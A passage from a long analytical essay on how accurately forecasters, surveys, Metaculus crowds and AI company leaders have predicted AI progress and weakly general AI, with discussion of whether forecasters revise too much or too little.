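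By Alexander's grading, five of the 2016 group's milestones had passed their median date by the end of 2022 without any system reaching them. Three of the five involved video games. One required AI to beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, which the researchers had expected in 2021. They underestimated AI on some language tasks, such as answering open-ended factual questions, but expected it to master games too early, particularly when it had little practice.

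### Predictions from company leaders

People who run AI companies have more often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions and had settled five by 4 September. The one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The failures included three predictions for 2025 by company heads. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code.

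One success in five is not a fair estimate of how reliable such people are, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and uses two language models to check its verdicts. The grade can also depend on a prediction's wording. In the fourth failure, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The site marked him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that hospitals still needed radiologists, but not whether AI reads scans better than they do.

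Todd thinks the company leaders' errors were small. He thinks someone would have done well by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. In comparing groups, the size of an error matters as much as its direction. A leader who is a year too early is closer than a panel whose forecast for the end of 2030 comes true within weeks of being made.

*AI 2027* is a good test of aggressive forecasting because it describes events month by month. In August 2026, sixteen months after publication, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, real progress matched about the first 11 to 14 months of the scenario, which put it two to five months behind. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

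This is a good result for a scenario built on the dates its authors considered most likely, since they expected reality to be somewhat slower. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But the team graded its own work and averaged many indicators. A scenario can also keep pace with revenue and benchmarks for a year and a half and still be wrong about the automated research that comes next.

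### Metaculus on other AI questions

Metaculus has done reasonably well on AI, though less well than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule, which uses only how often something has happened before. The forecasts scored 1.25 points better than the rule on all questions and 0.88 points better on those about AI. The AI advantage is about 70% of the overall one, though Alexander describes it as about half. He points out that Metaculus may simply ask harder questions about AI.

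In Steinhardt's ranking for 2023, Metaculus and his own forecast came first, ahead of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters and the Hypermind group. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by how their forecasts for 2024 compared with newer ones on Metaculus.

None of these results involves a date many years away. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Metaculus crowd's forecast of the best score by February 2023 was about 25 times the actual one, the site's largest known error on anything close to the four tests.

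### Median dates that have passed

At least three of Metaculus's median dates for weakly general AI have passed. In 2023 the median was at one point 18 October 2025, and The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. Around the end of 2024 the median was 14 October 2026. The question was still open on 26 October 2026.

A single missed median is only weak evidence that a forecaster is too optimistic, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see half of their median dates pass without the event. An overly optimistic forecaster might miss 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a calibrated one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the miss, the chance that the forecaster is too optimistic rises to 60%.

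The three misses are weaker evidence than misses on three unrelated questions would be, because they concern a single event. If the system hasn't arrived by October 2026, it can't have arrived by either of the earlier dates. Suppose the crowd's forecast in early 2023 had a median wait of two and three-quarter years, to January 2026, and a constant hazard. Once 18 October 2025 had passed without the system, that forecast implied a 94% chance that January 2026 would too. It also implied about a 40% chance of no system by 14 October 2026, and therefore of all three misses, so they would not be surprising even if the forecast was accurate.

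The misses aren't final either, because voters could later decide that a model released before one of those dates, such as GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), had qualified.

Another reason not to judge the question by the medians whose dates have passed is that we can see a forecast was too early once its date goes by, but we can't tell that one was too late until the system exists. Until then, every known error will be a forecast that was too early. The next table assumes that the system arrives on 3 September 2027, the median from October 2026.

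| Forecast made | Median date | Error if the system arrives on 3 September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 20 years too late |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | more than 8 years too late |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 16 months too late |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 2 months too late |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | about 20 months too early |
| Around the end of 2024 | 14 October 2026 | almost 11 months too early |

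On that assumption, the worst forecasts were those from 2021 and early 2022 that predicted a late arrival, and the forecasts whose dates have already passed were fairly close. If the system instead arrives in 2032, the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were six or nearly six years too early, and the April 2022 median was only about four years too late. The October 2021 forecast looks inaccurate in both cases.

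A single outcome can be strong evidence when a forecaster has almost ruled it out. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours, answer expert questions and solve programming problems. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, so they thought there was about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035. If one appears in 2030, it will be much stronger evidence about their judgement than three missed medians are about Metaculus's.

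Testing whether a group's median dates are generally too early requires many separate questions. If the group is calibrated and the questions are unrelated, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of 20 median dates will pass before the event happens. But questions about AI are seldom unrelated, because one new method can settle several of them at once.

### Low on benchmarks, early on weakly general AI

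Forecasters underestimated AI on nearly every test but still expected weakly general AI too soon, partly because mostly different people made the two kinds of forecast. The lowest benchmark forecasts came from superforecasters, broad panels and surveys of researchers, whereas Metaculus forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU quite well.

The same person could be too late on one test and too early on the whole question, because AI must pass all four tests and the last one it passes sets the date. Suppose someone expects AI to master the mathematics test in 2027 and the Atari game in 2026, and so predicts 2027 for passing both. If AI masters the mathematics in 2024 but the game only in 2028, the forecast was three years too late on mathematics and one year too early on passing both. The known errors fit this pattern, since researchers in 2016 and the Metaculus crowd both expected AI to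 make faster progress on Atari games than it did.

People who consider the tests one at a time may also be too optimistic, since an 84% chance of passing each of four independent tests gives only about a 50% chance of passing them all.

Companies' incentives probably widen the gap, since laboratories compete on benchmarks such as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified but have little reason to run the four tests for weakly general AI. Forecasters may have underestimated the chance that companies would not run these tests at all. Cybench forecasters had a different concern, that companies would withhold their results, and they overestimated that risk.

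Outside laboratories too, ordinary projects can be harder for AI than examinations. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's check of predictions for that year, concludes that AI was still very far from organising a wedding for 100 guests by itself. It attributes this to poor reliability and judgement, which a suspicious judge in a Turing test might also expose.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

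People who predict next year's scores well may be no better at predicting a date ten years away, which is the usual objection to all this evidence. The 2022 tournament supports this objection, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later.

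Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 when the two men compared their views, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differed mainly over whether high scores bring general AI closer, which a year of good scores can't settle. Hadshar says that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, with little evidence of the same skill in technical fields or over long periods.

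The tournament's result is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Participants' accuracy scores came from only 38 questions, many of them about hydrogen, nuclear weapons or other subjects unrelated to AI. The groups' average scores were also within 0.18 standard deviations of each other. With so few questions and such small differences, the analysis could easily have missed a real connection. The institute expects to learn more when the next set of questions resolves in 2030.

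Many long-range forecasts depend on short-range ones. LEAP's experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median for eight hours was 2030, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply. When the horizon reached three hours in May, those who had expected that in December had to either bring the eight-hour date forward or find a reason to expect an even sharper slowdown. Repeated short-range misses in the same direction are evidence against any long-range forecast that relies on the same trend.

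This reply helps less with weakly general AI, whose arrival date probably depends on when AI passes the Turing test and the Atari game test. A forecaster whose FrontierMath forecast was too low has learned little about either. Forecasts about expert-judged conversations and games learned from the screen would be the most relevant, but hardly any have resolved.

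## Whether forecasters react too little or too much

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still revise badly. For example, a forecaster might get one clue a day about whether an event will happen, each right 75% of the time, and always forecast 75% or 25% depending on the latest clue. Events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster ignores all earlier clues, so the forecasts are no more accurate after a month than on the first day. Augenblick and Rabin use a forecaster like this to explain why comparing forecasts with outcomes can miss bad revision.

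The forecasters who greatly underestimated AI performance on MATH and at the mathematics olympiad may have started from a poor estimate and revised it sensibly, so their errors don't show that they reacted too slowly to news.

Researchers can judge forecast revisions before a question resolves. One way is to check whether the revisions keep going in the same direction. Another is to compare how much a forecast moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes.

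### Revisions that keep going the same way

If a forecaster's upward revisions are usually followed by more upward revisions, the earlier ones were too small. This test needs many questions. A forecast can fall every day simply because a deadline is approaching, so the sample must also include the rare cases in which the event happens.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined roughly 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a rise one day generally made a fall the next day more likely, which the author attributed to noise in questions with few forecasters. The largest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1 between one day's change and the next. A rise of one percentage point therefore predicted a further rise of about a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter to most readers. This day-to-day correlation doesn't show whether a crowd takes a year to absorb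 news.

The median for weakly general AI has moved in much longer runs in one direction. It moved 15 years later between August 2020 and October 2021, then about 21 years earlier, from 2047 to January 2026, by the first months of 2023. During the move to earlier dates, only one of the changes between known readings was towards a later date. A forecaster who matched the median of January 2032 in late April 2022 would have had to move their forecast six years earlier within about a year to keep matching it.

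The median's drift after the papers of spring 2022 may reflect underreaction, but it could also reflect later news, including ChatGPT, and newcomers' forecasts replacing older ones. Forecasters who each revise fully, but on different days, would also produce the same drift as forecasters who each revise too little.

The runs also ended without warning. The median moved later between early 2023 and late 2024, earlier around the o3 announcement, later again until July 2026, and then almost a year earlier by October. A reader who expected the median to keep moving later at the end of 2021, or to keep moving earlier in the spring of 2023, would have got the direction wrong. Six runs on one question are too few to show a general tendency. The test is also meant for probabilities, since even a rational forecaster's median can drift.

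### Extrapolating the forecast itself

In March 2023 Gabe M, a commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, extrapolated the drift with a straight line through the history of Metaculus's median for the harder question, about a general AI system. The median had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. On that line, the forecast date and the current date would coincide on 9 October 2025, which Gabe M took as the extrapolated arrival of AGI.

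After another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the chart changed direction around December 2021, Gabe M fitted a new line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards. The new line had a slope of 16 years per year and projected that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

That date comes from extrapolating the median, which was about ten years away. If the median moved 16 years earlier each year while the calendar advanced by one, the gap would shrink by 17 years a year and close in about seven months.

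No such system appeared, and the harder question was still open in October 2026. The line measured how fast opinion was changing, and opinion can move by ten years in a few months without AI getting any closer to passing the tests. The result also depended heavily on the starting point. Leaving out the forecasts from before 2022 made the arrival date almost two years earlier. A third commenter, dsj, thought the data could equally show one steep revision in early 2022 and little change since, in which case there was no steady trend to extend.

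Even if forecasters had underreacted, that would only have justified moving the forecast somewhat further, to the date the evidence supported, and not continuing to move it at the same rate until it reached the current date.

### Movement without greater certainty

Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no forecast as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%. They measure a forecaster's movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. Over any period, a rational forecaster's movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. If the period runs until the outcome is known, uncertainty ends at zero, so movement must on average equal the uncertainty of the opening forecast.

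The result follows from the rule that tomorrow's forecast, q, must on average equal today's, p. The expected squared change and the expected reduction in uncertainty then both equal the average of q² minus p².

Suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 60%, back to 50%, then up to 60% again. Each change adds 0.01 to the movement, for a total of 0.03, but uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The forecast has moved three times as much as the 0.01 drop in uncertainty seems to justify.

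But a rational person could easily produce that path. If three pieces of news arrive, each equally likely to move the forecast up or down ten points, there are eight possible paths, all with a movement of 0.03. Six of them end at 40% or 60%, with a reduction of 0.01, and the other two end at 20% or 80%, with a reduction of 0.09. The average reduction is 0.03, equal to the movement, as the theorem requires, even though three-quarters of the paths appear to move too much when viewed on their own.

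A single forecaster's series of forecasts can show irrationality only if it is extremely erratic. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) above about 2.07, whatever the news. Exceeding that in steps of ten percentage points would take more than 200 changes.

Augenblick and Rabin therefore pooled many paths. Their largest set of personal forecasts came from 3,408 volunteers, who made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Excess movement seems to be a personal habit, since people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

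Prices for sports matches on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. During baseball games, an algorithm's estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little. The exchange may have done better than the volunteers because traders can make money from other people's overreactions, though sports and geopolitics also differ in many ways.

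*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) applied the same measures to the second half of each Metaculus question's life. Across 5,335 questions, average movement was 0.0238 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0191, so movement exceeded the reduction by about 25%. For the 199 questions about AI, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144, a difference of about 52%. The post concludes that one can't reject rational updating, because the average p-value was above 0.4 in both groups.

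That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The post averages the p-values of individual questions, and a single question can rarely fail the test. The post also seems to include forecasts of quantities and dates, to which the test doesn't apply in this form. The excess on AI questions might be real, but finding out would require a pooled test on yes-or-no questions.

The calculation can be done roughly for weakly general AI by assuming that probability is spread evenly between the quartile dates. On that assumption, the crowd's chance of arrival by 1 November 2029 was about 61% in late 2024, 75% after the fall around o3, 59% in June 2026 and 75% in October 2026. The movement is 0.07 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.05, an excess of about 40%. These readings are close to the turning points, which exaggerates the excess, because one large change adds more to movement than several small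 ones with the same total. The result also comes from a single path with very little movement. Still, after nearly two years of news, the crowd's 75% date was within a month of its position around the end of 2024.

### What good forecasters do

The volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data came from a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used four years of the same tournament to study how the best forecasters revise their forecasts. They studied 515 people and 481 questions, half of which were open for less than 81 days. They measured each person's habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that the same lucky guesses couldn't affect both.

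The average person made an opening forecast and one revision per question, changing the probability by 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues grouped people by whether they revised more or less often than the median, and by whether they did so in larger or smaller steps. The table gives each group's Brier score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 where always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Typical revision | Revised rarely | Revised often |
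|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small steps | 0.394 | 0.292 |

Making small revisions and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started out no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. They also logged in more and followed more links to the news.

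This doesn't mean that forecasters should deliberately make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, scores got worse by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, so by this measure most underreacted, though only slightly.

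Yet when the same researchers applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, they found too much movement, mostly among people who made large revisions. The two findings are compatible. If someone starts at 90% when the evidence supports 50%, all their movement back toward 50% counts as excess. If they stop at 65%, they have also revised too little.

In an experiment within the tournament, the organisers gave about half the participants an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. The trained group made revisions 12% smaller than the others and had better scores, and the smaller revisions accounted for about 29% of the improvement. The training didn't recommend small revisions, so they probably came from better habits of thought.

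### Small steps in a field that changes fast

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where large shifts are common. They give the example of drug trials, in which little happens for months and then one result resolves much of the uncertainty. In AI, benchmark scores come out every week, but a launch such as GPT-4's or a report like METR's on Anthropic can contain more information than the previous six months of news.

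Atanasov and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the tournament covered turbulent events such as the Arab Spring. But about 77% of the questions that had a status quo ended with it intact, which favours forecasters who start near the status quo and move slowly. They also analysed separately the questions that ended in change or in which timing didn't matter. For those questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was only a third as strong, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The sample of 165 people may have been too small to show a clear link. But these questions are the most like a forecast of AI's arrival, and they provide the least support for taking small steps.

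The size of a step also depends on whether it is measured in years or in probability, so we can't tell from the number of years alone whether a fall was too large. Superforecasters in the tournament changed their forecasts by 11 points on average. The Metaculus median's sharp falls in April 2022, around o3 and in 2026 were each a change of about 12 points in probability, which would have been unremarkable for a single superforecaster. But a crowd of 1,700 should normally move less than one person, because its members don't all revise together, so the falls may still have been too large.

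### Reasons to move too little

Psychologists have long found that people tend to revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they already have and adjust it too little. A forecaster who has published a date has an extra reason to stay near it, because a large change invites criticism that the earlier date was wrong. Atanasov and colleagues point out that politicians prefer to say their views have "evolved".

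Anchoring doesn't explain the AI Futures Project's behaviour very well. The team shortened its timelines in April 2026, only months after the press had treated the longer ones as a retreat, and shortened them again in November. Forecasters who have a model and publish their reasons seem to revise their forecasts when the inputs change, even if the revision is embarrassing.

Expecting a return to an older trend is harder to call a mistake. If the old trend and a newer, faster one seem equally likely to continue, a forecast halfway between them, like Todd's in 2025, is reasonable. A forecaster who still gives the old trend half the weight after another year of fast progress is underreacting.

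People may also wait to revise their forecasts because they can't yet tell real progress from hype. An anonymous commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* argued that before the public could use the models, news about AI sounded as breathless as promotion for cryptocurrency scams. Most people could learn only by trying GPT-4 that it worked, unlike IBM's Watson, which had caused similar excitement years before. On this view, the large revisions of early 2023 weren't late, because the evidence was only a few months old for most forecasters. The same argument weakens Zvi's complaint about the late reaction to METR's report, at least for people who couldn't check Anthropic's own claims.

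### Reasons to move too much

People tend to judge things more likely when they can easily recall examples, and vivid events are easy to recall. A conversation with ChatGPT is more memorable than a table of scores, even if the table contains more evidence about the four tests.

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, analyse a related mistake, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before the news. Someone who was 90% sure might reason as if they had been 70% sure, then hear supporting evidence and end up at 80%, less confident than before. Such a person's opinions follow the latest signals and never settle. If many forecasters made this mistake, their median would move earlier after each impressive launch and later in between, much as the Metaculus median did from 2024 to 2026, though changes in who was forecasting could produce the same pattern.

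Herding might amplify these moves. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes its author's own habit of revising late, often when a question reaches the site's front page, and usually towards the crowd. A commenter on Leong's post wondered whether newcomers were following the crowd in April 2022, adding that no money was at stake and that people might be using a charged question to signal which group they belonged to.

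When a question might not settle for decades, forecasters face no penalty for panicking after a launch or for ignoring the question for three years. These weak incentives should make forecasts less careful in general, leading to underreaction as well as overreaction.

Augenblick and colleagues found, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. This could happen if people can't judge how informative a signal is and so treat most signals as moderately informative.

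In the two-world example, where the median wait is 4.06 years, news with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should bring the median forward by two months, and news with a ratio of 3 should bring it forward by 16 months. A forecaster who treats both as having a ratio of 1.5 brings it forward by eight months each time, which is four times the correct shift for the weaker news and half the correct shift for the stronger news.

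If AI forecasters behave like the participants in the experiment, they move too much after routine releases and too little after the few events that change the outlook. The Metaculus series is consistent with that. The fall around o3 reversed within a year, whereas the fall of April 2022 continued for months and the median never went back to the 2040s. But the researchers knew how strong each signal in the experiment was, and nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a model launch. Calling a signal strong because the median kept falling afterwards would be circular.

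### When a still median is right

Small day-to-day changes in a single forecast can't be strong evidence that it is irrational, though extremely erratic changes can be. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. If his chance starts at 50% and no gaffe occurs, a rational forecast rises towards 100% in tiny daily steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing.

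A median can also stay the same for good reasons while laboratories release better models every month. Forecasters may have expected those models, or the models may have improved at research mathematics and programming but not at the harder tests. A forecaster who applied the criteria strictly could have read every launch post of early 2026 and been right not to change the forecast.

How the forecast date changes over time helps to distinguish this from inattention. Forecasters who pay attention and see nothing surprising should gradually move the date later, as the Metaculus crowd did from February to July 2026, whereas a neglected forecast keeps the same date. Another sign that forecasters are paying attention is that the quartile dates move while the median barely changes, as happened after GPT-5.

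Related questions are informative too, because attentive forecasters should notice when their answers conflict. In March 2023, the commenter Christopher King pointed out that Metaculus put superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI, but put a general AI system, which is less demanding than superintelligence, about eight years after it. By October 2026 the figures were about 28 and 38 months. Forecasters took years to remove most of the conflict, and the small mismatch that remained between the medians is harmless. The forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* includes a complaint that forecasters still hadn't fixed an inconsistency in Metaculus's answers after at least two people had pointed it out. One participant doubted that crowd forecasts had any proven value over such long periods.

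Metaculus's button for reaffirming a forecast shows that someone returned to the question, but they may not have thought about it again. In the tournament, people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others, even though they logged in more. A short note on what the forecaster read, and why it was no more likely if weakly general AI arrives early than if it arrives late, would be much better evidence that they had good reason to leave the forecast unchanged.
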